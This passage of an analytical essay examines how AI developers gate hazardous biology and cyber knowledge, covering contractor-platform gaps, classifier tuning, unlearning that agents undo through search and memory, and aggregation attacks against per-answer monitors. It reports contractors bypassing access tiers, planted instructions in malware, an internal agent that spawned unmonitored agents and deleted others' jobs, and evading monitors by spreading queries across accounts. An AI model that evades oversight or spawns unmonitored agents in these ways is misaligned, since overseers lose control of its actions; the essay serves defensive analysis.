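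The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating fixed answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic acknowledges that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for. It adds that a malicious person could probably have gained access by getting a job with a vendor, for example in red-teaming, where people deliberately try to get harmful answers out of a model.

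Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search for harmful biology in everything people had typed during those months. The table shows what the model flagged as high risk and how much of it staff read.

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
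| Everything else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is fairly good evidence about ordinary contractors, but weaker evidence about the malicious red-teamer Anthropic describes, because their transcripts would have looked like everyone else's red-teaming. If ten of the 378 had been genuine attempts to get help with a weapon, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 43% chance of missing all ten. The search also relied on Sonnet 5 to detect harmful conversations that someone may have deliberately disguised.

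Anthropic has since corrected its previous Risk Report, from February 2026, which had not considered the feedback platforms. It now rates the risk its models posed at that time as low instead of very low, and thinks it more likely that it has missed other similar gaps. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers such gaps the right thing to worry about. If someone reported getting past the classifiers, thezvi would think there was a good chance they had gone around them instead of finding a jailbreak.

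A few contractors at data-labelling vendors bypassed access tiers by exploiting a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software call a model. They used it to run models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without its blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. It reports that nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

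A developer who tested its gates only by trying jailbreaks would have missed all three failures, because none of them involved evading a classifier. The contractors' messages never reached one, and the fault at OpenAI was in the identity checks.

### Gates that stayed shut

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a broad classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. When the classifier fired, the system passed the question to Opus 5 as a fallback. This often happened to questions about symptoms and laboratory results. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task and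 that the blocking became a running joke.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, with advice from outside experts, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

The 85% reduction in blocked questions is a large improvement for users, but it is little evidence about safety. Suppose people ask 10,000 biology questions, ten of them from someone planning harm. If the old classifier blocked 9,000 questions, the new one blocks 1,350, which could include all ten harmful questions or none of them. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement doesn't give the rate.

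The update mainly helped patients, students and doctors. Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so it remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Until a verification programme opened, any answer the institute's vaccine designer got about viral surface proteins would still have come from Opus 5.

Vetted users have also faced refusals and lost access. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier model for approved security researchers, responded to only 57.3% of the requests in OpenAI's test of advanced attacks, and researchers complained of persistent refusals. OpenAI warns Daybreak customers that some safeguards can still block clearly defensive work after approval. Vetted users of Anthropic's Mythos 5 temporarily lost access to the model in 2026. Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations after the government lifted export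 controls.

### What companies can see

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies that run the access tiers. They choose what to disclose, and a company that looks harder for its own mistakes will seem to make more of them. According to The Next Web, no competitor has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of the contractor gap, but that doesn't show that the others had no such gap.

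Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of abuse from December 2025 to August 2026, which involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The absence of Fable and Mythos cases is only weak evidence that the stricter gates on those models work, because Fable was available for less than three of those nine months, Mythos had few users, and the report could not include abuse that nobody detected.

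Even detected cases can be hard to classify. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) relays a New York Times article about several cases in the same report. Scientists had used Claude for work that could aid weapons development, and Anthropic could not determine whether their purpose was legitimate. If the company can't determine this even with access to the conversations, an outsider can't calculate how often its gates make the wrong decision.

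How much a mistake matters also depends on what the gated model can do. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need for a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that most of this judgement rests on human evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three of them gave feedback on chemical weapons.

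No trial has compared a gated deployment with a filtered one. Such a trial would need two versions of one model, one trained without the hazardous material and the other trained on everything but released in tiers. Testers with equal time and money would try to get hazardous help from each, including by applying for access under false pretences or taking a job with a contractor. Vetted researchers would also do their normal work with both, to measure how much each version hinders it. Without such a trial, the incidents can show how gates fail but not whether removal would work better overall.

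### Agents inherit the access

All these programmes vet people and organisations, and an agent gets its access from the account or project it runs in. Under Daybreak, software that holds an API key from an enabled project can request reduced refusals, with no separate check on what the software is or what it will read. Even the hardware keys only protect access when a person signs in.

This matters because the work often exposes agents to hostile material. An analyst with Blue access might ask an agent to examine malware whose author has planted instructions in the code. The analyst has passed every check, but the agent reading those instructions refuses less often than usual. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards bring risks from misaligned models as well as from misuse. It advises customers to run agents in isolated environments and to specify which systems and actions are authorised.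 It strongly encourages, but does not require, automatic review of actions that need special permission.

An incident inside Anthropic shows how access can spread from one agent to others. According to thezvi's account of the Risk Report, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task in a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started more agents, and old instructions let them run unmonitored and without asking permission. Anthropic noticed only because an agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. The incident involved no hazardous knowledge, but the new agents got access without anyone deciding they should have it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes wider monitoring of internal agents, and controls still being built to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weak safeguards. Standards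 for vetting an agent itself are a separate matter and much less developed.

### The reply that layers compensate

The companies combine several safeguards. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic described four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of completed conversations, and rapid response to new jailbreaks. Vetting is meant to compensate when a customer needs looser classifiers. By May 2025, Anthropic was exempting some users from its classifiers after manually checking their organisation, their compliance with its policies and their information security. OpenAI makes a similar case for Rosalind, where monitoring and revocation of access replace real-time blocking.

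Some evidence supports this argument. Anthropic still had the contractors' raw transcripts, so it could search them months later. When OpenAI's faulty verification let a person into Blue, the models' trained refusals still applied. Companies can also watch for patterns across many conversations. In remarks quoted by KEYT, Anthropic argues that this lets providers see threats that even governments cannot.

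How much layers help depends on whether they fail separately. Suppose an attacker has to get past three layers, which fail to stop the attacker with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, and that a single fault disables all three with probability $c$. If the layers are otherwise independent, the chance that the attacker gets through is

$$P = c + (1 - c)\,p_1 p_2 p_3.$$

If each layer fails one time in ten and there is no common fault, $P$ is 0.001. Adding a 1% chance of a common fault raises $P$ to about 0.011, eleven times as high, and improving the individual layers would then hardly lower it. These numbers are only illustrative, but the contractor flag was a common fault, because it disabled both blocking and logging for people whose vetting Anthropic had left to vendors.

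The remedy is to add safeguards that no single setting can disable. Logging could run on a system that no request can turn off, and someone could regularly send test requests through every route to confirm that the classifiers check them. Removing the knowledge is another such safeguard, since no flag can restore what a model never learned. Most of the 50,000 contractors probably had no need for advanced virology, and a filtered model would have kept it from them even when the gate failed, with little effect on ordinary conversation. But their job was to help improve the models Anthropic sells, and the red-teamers had to test whether those models would give dangerous answers. Some contractors would therefore have needed the full model, and Anthropic would still have had to guard it.

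## Can an agent regain the knowledge from search, memory and reasoning?

Removing virology knowledge from a model's weights does little good if an agent built on that model can look up the same facts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists this among the limits of any safeguard added in training.

### An open-book exam

*Deep Ignorance* tests this directly. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP biology papers. An expert had to be able to answer without the abstract, while a non-expert had to find the question hard without it and trivial with it. The models then took the exam closed-book, with only the question, and open-book, with the abstract in the context.

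The filtered models and the unfiltered one both did well in the open-book exam. Circuit breaking was more useful here than against ordinary fine-tuning, which had quickly undone it. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even when given the answer. But no defence worked against an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

The filtered models' success is unsurprising, since anyone who could read the abstract could answer the question. The exam shows that filtering leaves reading comprehension intact. It doesn't test whether a filtered model could find the right paper among thousands, notice that two papers disagree, or adapt a published method when it fails. A model trained on extensive virology data may still be better at all three.

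The same ability would let the institute's biosecurity agent run on filtered weights and read from a guarded database. Circuit breaking would probably prevent that, so it is better suited to a model the developer intends to publish than to one that has to serve vetted users.

### What search gives back

*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* measured how much unlearned knowledge a model regains when it can search. The targets were harmless, namely the contents of copyrighted books and facts about public figures. Higher scores mean the answers contained more of the supposedly forgotten material.

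| Target | Original model, no tools | Unlearned, no tools | Unlearned, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 |
| Public figures | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 |

With tools, the unlearned model knew more about the public figures than the original had known without them.

The researchers then trained the model not to search for the target knowledge. The model acted in a simulated environment with search and database tools, and a second model graded each whole run. A safe refusal scored +1, a suspicious search scored −0.5 even if it found nothing, and an answer that revealed the target scored −2. This training lowered the public-figures score from 68.6 to 47.5, close to its level without tools. The score on neighbouring facts, which the model was supposed to keep, also fell, from 60.6 to 55.8.

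This training gives the agent a habit of avoiding a subject, so it is more like refusal training than removing knowledge. The experiment assumed an attacker who chooses the agent's prompts and tools but doesn't change its weights. An attacker who fine-tuned the model could presumably remove the habit, as with other trained refusals.

Search can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), eight models gave harmful answers to 24.6% of harmful requests without retrieval and to 46.4% as agents with web search. A runtime filter on the finished answers cut the agents' rate to 5.1%, but it also wrongly flagged 21–25% of harmless answers, compared with 7–9% without retrieval.

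### Weights, memory and tools together

In October 2026, Lin and colleagues proposed a definition of agent unlearning that judges an agent by the route through which it reveals the most hazardous knowledge. For tools, the definition requires that the agent no longer tend to seek the information out; a guardrail that blocks a particular call is not enough.

The experiments used 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. They tested three unlearning methods on two models of about 8 billion parameters. Each method was meant to remove the answers to 200 questions and keep the other 3,800. The models were then given a memory store, a local search tool, or both. The table shows averages across the three methods. Scores measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one, as a percentage.

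| Condition | Llama, forget | Llama, keep | Qwen, forget | Qwen, keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 39.5 | 44.5 | 19.9 | 25.3 |
| With memory | 40.9 | 62.6 | 26.5 | 51.0 |
| With search | 15.9 | 21.6 | 9.9 | 13.0 |
| With both | 17.9 | 26.0 | 23.2 | 53.7 |

Memory raised the forget score in five of the six cases, and Lin and colleagues conclude that it can restore unlearned answers. However, the paper is inconsistent about what information the agent had access to. It describes stores built from the profiles of all 200 authors, but also states that the memory and search files contained no record of the authors to be forgotten. If the second statement is right, the agent can't have retrieved the missing facts. In that case, the notes on other authors may have helped it phrase answers in the expected way, which would raise a word-overlap score.

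The results with search are also hard to interpret, because scores fell both on the forget questions and on everything the agent was meant to keep. Qwen with search left between 24.5% and 58% of the forget questions blank, depending on the unlearning method. These blanks can't be counted as forgetting, because the agent was broken.

Whichever description of the stores is correct, the unlearning method that gave Qwen the lowest forget score from its weights alone (16.8) gave the complete agent the highest (36.9). A developer who chose a method by testing only the bare model would have chosen the worst one for the agent.

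Even when the hazardous knowledge is absent from its weights, an agent that finds a protocol online can save a summary in memory for later sessions. *Agentic Unlearning* therefore requires that the agent's memory start without the removed information and that the agent be unable to write it back.

### Is filtering worth its cost?

In early 2026 Jerry Wei explained on X why Anthropic had decided against relying on data filtering to prevent help with chemical and biological weapons. He recommended Constitutional Classifiers instead, which monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block harmful content, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Wei co-authored the company's paper on Constitutional Classifiers and has worked in alignment science and safeguards research at Anthropic since April 2024, according to *Jerry Wei Research Resume*.

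Wei granted that filtering would protect against both jailbreaks and theft if it worked. But filtering out only text directly about such weapons had made little difference to what the models could do. Broader filtering had given mixed results, and making it work would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became far less useful to scientists. Wei expected the problem to grow as AI systems "use tools to do their own research" instead of relying on what they learned in training. Anthropic had also tried filtering "this kind of data", which Wei didn't specify further, and found that it gave too little assurance.

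In the online discussion that followed, one participant extended the point about tools, arguing that an agent could still reach dangerous knowledge through search and reasoning even if a filter left no trace of it in the weights, harmed nothing else and survived fine-tuning. To prevent that, the developer would need either a model that declines to use those routes or a monitor that catches it when it does. A developer with either, the participant argued, would not need the filter.

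The first half of this argument is right, and the open-book exam supports it. The last step holds only if runtime safeguards almost never fail, but Anthropic's contractor platforms ran for eleven months with their safeguards switched off. A filter also gives the monitor more activity to detect, because a filtered agent has to run searches and open papers before it can answer.

Other replies questioned the evidence. A member of the *Deep Ignorance* team welcomed the statement but asked how careful the filter was and how much the dangerous abilities had fallen compared with neighbouring legitimate ones. They asked whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless biology, which had prevented most of the damage in *Deep Ignorance*. It was also unclear whether the tests were textbook questions or expert-designed tasks for agents, and whether Anthropic had run the full experiments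 or extrapolated from simpler ones. Another participant asked what had changed since Anthropic's encouraging results of August 2025.

Possibly nothing had changed, because Chen and Wei were asking different questions. Chen and colleagues asked whether filtering lowers a model's score on proxy questions, and found that it cut the margin above chance by about a third. Wei was asking whether filtering makes a model unhelpful to someone planning an attack, which is much harder to achieve. A partial reduction can be useful as one safeguard among several and still be too small to rely on alone. Anthropic continued to support research into controlling what a model knows. Its later post on removable modules, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, calls filtering "a blunt instrument", mainly because it yields only one version of a model.

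I would not treat Wei's account as settling the matter, because Anthropic has not published the experiments behind it.

### Working out what is missing

Search and memory return only what somebody has written down, but an agent might also reconstruct a missing fact by reasoning from what it still knows. People worked out every existing dangerous technology, so in principle a capable enough model could do it again.

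The simplest case is a fact that follows from other facts. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning superficial if the model loses a fact but keeps others that imply it. Deep unlearning of a fact $k$ requires

$$k \notin \mathrm{Cl}_{\mathcal{R}}(\mathcal{K} \setminus U),$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is everything the model knew, $U$ is what it has lost, and $\mathrm{Cl}_{\mathcal{R}}$ adds whatever follows by a set of rules $\mathcal{R}$. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives a harmless failure. A model appeared to have unlearned that the company Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still knew that Oxford owns Brookfield Office Properties, which in turn owns the building. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) works backwards from the target to choose which supporting facts to cut. In virology many of those supporting facts would be ordinary biology,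 so thorough removal runs into the problem of entangled knowledge again.

Most scientific knowledge can't be deduced so directly. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) starts from an older distinction between arbitrary facts, such as the year a novel came out, and systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger. A model has to see an arbitrary fact to know it, but can work out a systematic one from rules. The paper places scientific discoveries between the two, because the evidence makes some candidates plausible without establishing which are correct. The team trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects, then checked the proposals against findings published after the models' training data ended. Some proposals matched these findings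 exactly.

They also proved that such a model must produce errors along with its discoveries. If $\gamma$ is the average chance that one of its plausible guesses is true, the expected ratio of discoveries to false guesses is

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

There is one false guess for each discovery at $\gamma = 0.5$ and nine at $\gamma = 0.1$, so how useful the guesses are depends on how easily someone can tell the true ones from the false.

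Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested more directly whether models can reconstruct knowledge they have unlearned. They made three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters unlearn 20 classic algorithms, one at a time. They gave each model programming problems that needed the missing algorithm, and let it run code and revise failed attempts. Without hints, nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any model. The largest model recovered Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths in 88.3% of attempts, but never recovered Strassen's fast way of multiplying matrices. With a step-by-step description in plain words, that model recovered Strassen's method in 88.3% of attempts, and two of the three models recovered all 20 algorithms at least once.

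These results suggest that small models fill gaps in their knowledge poorly on their own but well with an outline, which a search might supply. The results can't establish a firm limit on what models can regain, because unlearning may have left traces that helped them or done damage that hindered them. For example, the largest model's score on a mathematics contest fell from 82.2% to 45.6% after it unlearned one of the hardest algorithms.

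Much larger systems have since done more than reinvent textbook algorithms. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that frontier models in 2026 contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and to a construction in which a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow blows up in finite time. A developer therefore can't assume that a model is unable to derive a theoretical result just because it wasn't trained on that result.

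This progress does not carry straight over to laboratory work, where checking is much slower. Suppose five details of a procedure are missing and a model guesses each correctly one time in three. If it can check each detail separately, it needs about 15 tries on average. If it learns only whether the whole procedure worked, each try has a $1/3^5$, or one in 243, chance of getting all five right and may take weeks. A proof checker or a test program gives feedback on single steps in seconds, but a failed cell culture often gives little clue to what went wrong. Some of the missing details are also arbitrary in the sense above, and some are manual skills that deduction cannot supply. Re-derivation is therefore a greater concern for exploit development, where an agent can run its code and see what happens, than for growing a virus. Better simulations or automated laboratories would narrow the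 difference.

### The same objection to gates

Gating has the same weakness if it covers only one store. When the institute refuses the staff agent a restricted protocol, the agent may find a similar one on the open web or piece it together from papers it is allowed to read. Label tracking doesn't help, because the web page is labelled public, and so is anything the agent deduces from it. Gating also usually leaves the full knowledge in the weights, so a gated agent has more to reason from than a filtered one.

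A check on the agent's answers is more robust because it applies wherever the information came from, but it can't stop a person from searching the web without an agent. For material already public, removal and gating can withhold only the agent's help in finding, understanding and applying it.

### Measuring what removal still adds

The useful quantity is the share of removal's benefit that survives once the agent has tools. Let $S$ be an agent's success rate on hazardous tasks or harmless stand-ins for them, with full or filtered weights:

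$$r = \frac{S(\text{full, tools}) - S(\text{filtered, tools})}{S(\text{full, no tools}) - S(\text{filtered, no tools})}.$$

The ratio $r$ is the share of removal's benefit that remains when the agent has tools. The public-figures results in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* allow a rough estimate for unlearning. Unlearning lowered the model's score from 57.7 to 44.6 without tools and from 74.6 to 68.6 with them, so $r = (74.6 - 68.6)/(57.7 - 44.6) \approx 0.46$, or nearly half. However, this was a small model answering questions about people whose biographies are easy to find.

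A proper experiment would train matching filtered and unfiltered models large enough to work as capable agents, with a harmless but specialised laboratory technique removed from the filtered models' training data. Each agent would work with three versions of a frozen copy of the web, one containing papers on the technique, one containing only neighbouring research, and one with neither. The last two would test whether the agent can reconstruct the technique without reading about it. For these tests, *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes the right safeguard, which is to remove both the target and everything that leads to it, then check independently whether the agent has recovered it. Models that never saw the material are cleaner subjects than unlearned ones. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before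 1931, which could be used to test the reconstruction of theoretical discoveries made since.

Novices would then use the agents over several weeks, with memory switched on, to carry out the technique and solve problems that no paper describes. The testers would run every condition with and without a monitor, and record the time taken and the number of attempts the monitor caught. If the filtered agent matched the unfiltered one after a few extra searches, and the monitor caught no more of its attempts, removal would add little protection for agents that can search. If the filtered agent lagged even with the right papers to hand, the weights would contain a skill that the agent can't replace by reading, and removal would be much more useful than the open-book exam suggests.

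## Can answers that are harmless one by one add up to a hazard?

A check on an agent's answers works wherever the information came from, but it is normally applied to one answer at a time. Someone who collects enough permitted answers may be able to work out one that the agent withholds. Researchers working on classified databases have studied this problem since the 1970s, and most of the remedies now proposed for agents are versions of theirs.

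### Inference and aggregation

*NCSC Technical Report*, a survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, distinguishes inference from aggregation. Inference is deducing highly classified information from less classified data that the user is allowed to see. Aggregation arises when a collection is more sensitive than any single item in it. The traditional example is an intelligence agency's telephone book. Each entry is unclassified, but the complete book is classified, perhaps because it would show how many people the agency employs and in which departments.

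Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, give an example of inference. A database holds the political donations of nine contributors but releases only group totals. The three contributors from the sugar industry gave $120,000 in total, and the three from the Northeast gave $90,000. Two people belong to both groups, so their donations cancel when one total is subtracted from the other, and the third sugar contributor must have given $30,000 more than the third Northeasterner. Anyone who knows that this Northeasterner gave $60,000 can work out that the sugar contributor gave $90,000. A user with all twelve group totals can work out all nine donations without knowing any of them in advance.

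A rule that checks each read separately would allow every step in both examples, since each telephone entry is unclassified and each total is one the database may release. Combining labels doesn't help either. Under the lattice rule for joining labels, a summary of any number of public items is itself public:

$$(0, \varnothing) \sqcup (0, \varnothing) \sqcup \dots \sqcup (0, \varnothing) = (0, \varnothing).$$

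Dobkin and colleagues objected in 1979 that information-flow control systems record where data came from, but not what it means or what the user has already learned. By their definition, a user compromises a database when they know any fact they are not permitted to know. This includes facts the user knew beforehand, which the database cannot check.

### Classical remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to give the combination a higher label than its parts. An agency can classify the whole telephone book and let an operator give out single numbers to callers who know whom they want. This becomes a burden when there are many requests. Another option is to split the data. Suppose a database has 1,000 records in ten blocks of 100, and any collection of more than 300 is sensitive. Each user could then have access to three blocks, but a user with a legitimate need for a record in a fourth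 would not get it. Ashby and colleagues add that some data is already public, so raising its label achieves nothing, and that relabelling one item can make new inferences possible.

Limiting the overlap between queries makes deduction slower. Suppose each query returns the total of exactly $k$ values, any two queries may share at most $r$ of those values, and the user already knows $l$ values. Dobkin and colleagues proved that the number of queries needed to work out a new value, $S$, satisfies

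$$S \ge 1 + \frac{k - (l + 1)}{r}.$$

With $k = 100$, $r = 1$ and $l = 0$, a user needs at least 100 queries. If two queries may share 99 values, the minimum falls to 2. A database that stops answering each user before they reach this minimum is safe from this kind of deduction, but it has to record every query and refuse honest analysts whose queries overlap.

History-based rules make access depend on what a person has already read. The best known is the Chinese Wall, which Brewer and Nash formalised in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). It comes from finance, where an analyst with inside information about one company must not advise its competitor. The rule groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes and lets an analyst open the files of only one company in each class. For example, an analyst may start with either Oil Company A or Oil Company B and then loses access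 to the other, but can still read Bank A's files.

Under this rule, a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest class, and sometimes more. If five analysts cover five different car makers but all choose Oil Company A, none of them can read Oil Company B's files. Two analysts could also defeat the rule by accident. One who reads both Oil Company A's and Bank A's files might copy a note about the oil company into the bank's files, where a colleague who covers Oil Company B could read it. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid an analyst from writing to one company's files while the analyst can read another's undisguised data, so an analyst with two clients can't write to either client's files.

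A database can also add noise to its answers. Differential privacy, a mathematical framework from 2006, adds controlled randomness so that no individual's data has much influence on the result. The noise makes answers less accurate, which is acceptable for statistics because a slightly wrong average is still useful. But a slightly wrong step in a vaccine protocol could ruin the experiment.

### Counting leakage in bits

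Information theory gives a common measure for all these cases. Let $Y$ be the withheld answer and $h$ the record of answers so far. The leakage is the fall in the asker's uncertainty about $Y$:

$$\text{leakage} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid h).$$

The entropy $H$ of $N$ equally likely candidates is $\log_2 N$ bits. Suppose a withheld answer is one of 1,024 equally likely candidates, so the asker starts with 10 bits of uncertainty. A gate blocks any answer that would reveal more than two bits. The asker then receives a series of answers that each rule out half of the remaining candidates.

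| Answers received | Candidates left | Uncertainty | Largest single leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 10 bits | None |
| 1 | 512 | 9 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 256 | 8 bits | 1 bit |
| 5 | 32 | 5 bits | 1 bit |
| 10 | 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Ten one-bit answers are enough to narrow 1,024 candidates to one, although each answer is within the two-bit limit. If the limit applied to the total, the gate would stop answering after the second question, leaving 256 candidates. A FIDES policy that permits one-bit answers has the same weakness unless it also limits their total.

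Dorothy Denning and Matthew Morgenstern proposed an early version of this measure for databases, which was the share of the original uncertainty that a piece of data removes. According to Ashby and colleagues, they also identified two serious drawbacks. The remaining uncertainty is very hard to calculate for real data, and the measure ignores how much work a deduction takes. For example, an encrypted message nearly always determines the original text, because trying every key would reveal it, but nobody can try them all in practice.

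### Why single answers can't be judged alone

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that checking outputs one at a time cannot guarantee safety. A filter can confirm that each text is permissible, but it cannot check what the user later assembles from those texts. They acknowledge that this argument is limited because the user has to know how the pieces fit together, and when the pieces are as small as single letters, that amounts to already knowing the answer. They conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and turn to access controls and user monitoring instead of relying on better classifiers.

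A year later, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a way to measure and limit the risk. They score an exchange by what the asker can infer afterwards. If $q$ is the withheld question, $a^*$ its correct answer and $p$ the asker's confidence in that answer, the leakage is

$$\mathrm{IIL} = p(a^* \mid h, q)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a^* \mid h, q)}{p(a^* \mid q)}.$$

The fraction is the asker's confidence after the exchange divided by their confidence before it. The factor in front gives more weight to cases where the asker ends up nearly sure. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first scores about 2.85 bits and the second about 0.03. Unlike ordinary entropy, the measure does not count anything that makes the asker more confident of a harmless conclusion.

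Suppose a safeguard keeps the expected leakage of any single answer below $\varepsilon$, even for the most revealing question. Glukhov and colleagues prove that

$$\text{total leakage over } k \text{ answers} \ \le\ k\varepsilon + \sum_{j=2}^{k} I_j,$$

where $I_j$ measures how far the $j$-th answer depends on the earlier ones once the asker's starting beliefs are taken into account. Under some assumptions about the model these terms are zero, and the total is at most $k\varepsilon$. Their example of such a safeguard gives the real answer with probability $t$ and otherwise returns an empty one. If the most revealing question would leak $I_{\max}$ without the safeguard, then $t = \min(\varepsilon / I_{\max},\, 1)$.

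To keep ten one-bit answers within two bits in total, the safeguard has to limit each to an average of 0.2 bits, so it answers only one question in five. An honest user with the same questions therefore gets a fifth of the usual benefit. The two-bit limit also holds only on average, and roughly one in three users who ask all ten questions would receive three or more answers.

Honest users lose this much because the safeguard has no record of earlier questions and must treat each one as part of a long series. A system that kept a record could answer the first two questions in full and then stop. Most honest users would never notice the limit, though a vaccine designer might. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that, under any safeguard that meets their condition, an honest user who needs an answer that the safeguard withholds from attackers can learn little more than $\varepsilon$ about it from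 each exchange.

### Whose account, and for how long?

A running account of answers works only if it covers everyone who can combine them. Brewer and Nash insist on keeping one record per person, rather than one for each combination of person and program, because otherwise an analyst could read two competitors' files by opening them in different programs. Similarly, a biologist who uses both the institute's public agent and its staff agent should have one allowance across the two.

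People can also pool their answers. If each account has a two-bit allowance, five accounts can together obtain all ten bits in the example. Agents that share a notebook pool their answers even if nobody intends it, because each can read what the others have learned. The institute would therefore have to set one allowance for the whole group that can read the notebook, which could quickly stop legitimate work in a busy laboratory.

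If an agent has long-term memory, its account should last at least as long as that memory, and longer if the users keep notes of their own. Suppose the staff agent saves a note after each session. By June it may hold ten answers that it collected one at a time in May, so resetting the allowance every night would be pointless while the notes remain.

When a model summarizes several sources, it can also add a conclusion that none of them contains. In a harmless example from a Canisius University blog, the author gave ChatGPT separate descriptions of two invented creatures, Omigars and Drevils, and asked about them together. ChatGPT concluded that Omigars might dislike the Drevils' barking, which neither description states. If both descriptions were public, the ordinary rule would label this conclusion public too, however sensitive it was.

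A person or system therefore has to assess the finished summary and raise its label where necessary. The Canisius paper considers using a more highly cleared model for this, but notes that if the checker decides an answer is Top Secret, the Secret-level model that produced it also becomes Top Secret, and its operators have to take it offline. Older inference systems avoided this problem because people wrote their rules and could review them all, whereas nobody can list every conclusion a language model might draw.

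### What history tracking has achieved

In the 1990s, database researchers Amihai Motro, Donald Marks and Sushil Jajodia proposed limiting how many records each user could see from a sensitive collection. The system would record exactly which ones each user had seen, so reading the same record twice would count once. The limit also covered other queries that would reveal the same data. For example, if everyone in Division A works in Building 1, a limit on the building's staff list has to apply to the division's list too. The method handled only simple queries on a single table, and a language model's answers are harder to count than database records.

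*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) defines a stateful defence for language models as one that reviews a user's past questions and answers together and blocks the user if they add up to misuse. The paper tests such defences with questions that weak models get wrong and well-guarded models refuse. Only 50 biology questions out of 4,800 candidates passed the selection. The defence relies on each user keeping the same account, so an attacker might evade it by switching accounts.

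Some products appear not to track users across conversations, even within one account. *The Violation State* (2026) reports a small test in which 30 separate conversations with one product repeatedly triggered its copyright safeguards. The product behaved the same way at the start of each conversation, and no account warning appeared. It may still have had a slower review process that the test was too short to trigger.

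*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tests a four-step monitor that tracks conversations across accounts.

1. An ordinary monitor scores each conversation for suspicion, from 0 to 1.
2. The system converts the conversation into a list of numbers representing its content, and places it in a cluster with similar conversations from any account.
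3. If a cluster collects enough moderately suspicious conversations, or a new one scores high without quite justifying a refusal, the system selects the most suspicious related ones.
4. A language model reads these together and decides whether to refuse the latest request.

The system compares each new conversation with a summary of each cluster instead of with every earlier conversation, so it is fast enough to run before the agent replies. Brown and colleagues tested it on simulated cyberattacks spread over several accounts and hidden among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations.

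An ordinary monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught only about 20% of these distributed attacks at modest false-alarm rates, though it caught nearly all attacks that took place within a single conversation. The tracking monitor detected the distributed attacks about 30% earlier than the ordinary one and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, which is a concern for companies with very many users. A team that knew its full design also attacked the tracking monitor for two months, and the researchers used the results to strengthen it. It unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks too, because attackers reuse similar wording across accounts.

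These results are encouraging for cybersecurity, but they don't transfer directly to hazardous knowledge. Stopping a cyberattack halfway can prevent the break-in, but someone who is cut off partway through a series of questions keeps what they have already learned and can take the remaining questions to another developer's model. Honest virologists may also be harder to tell apart from attackers, since a whole laboratory might ask closely related questions from different accounts.

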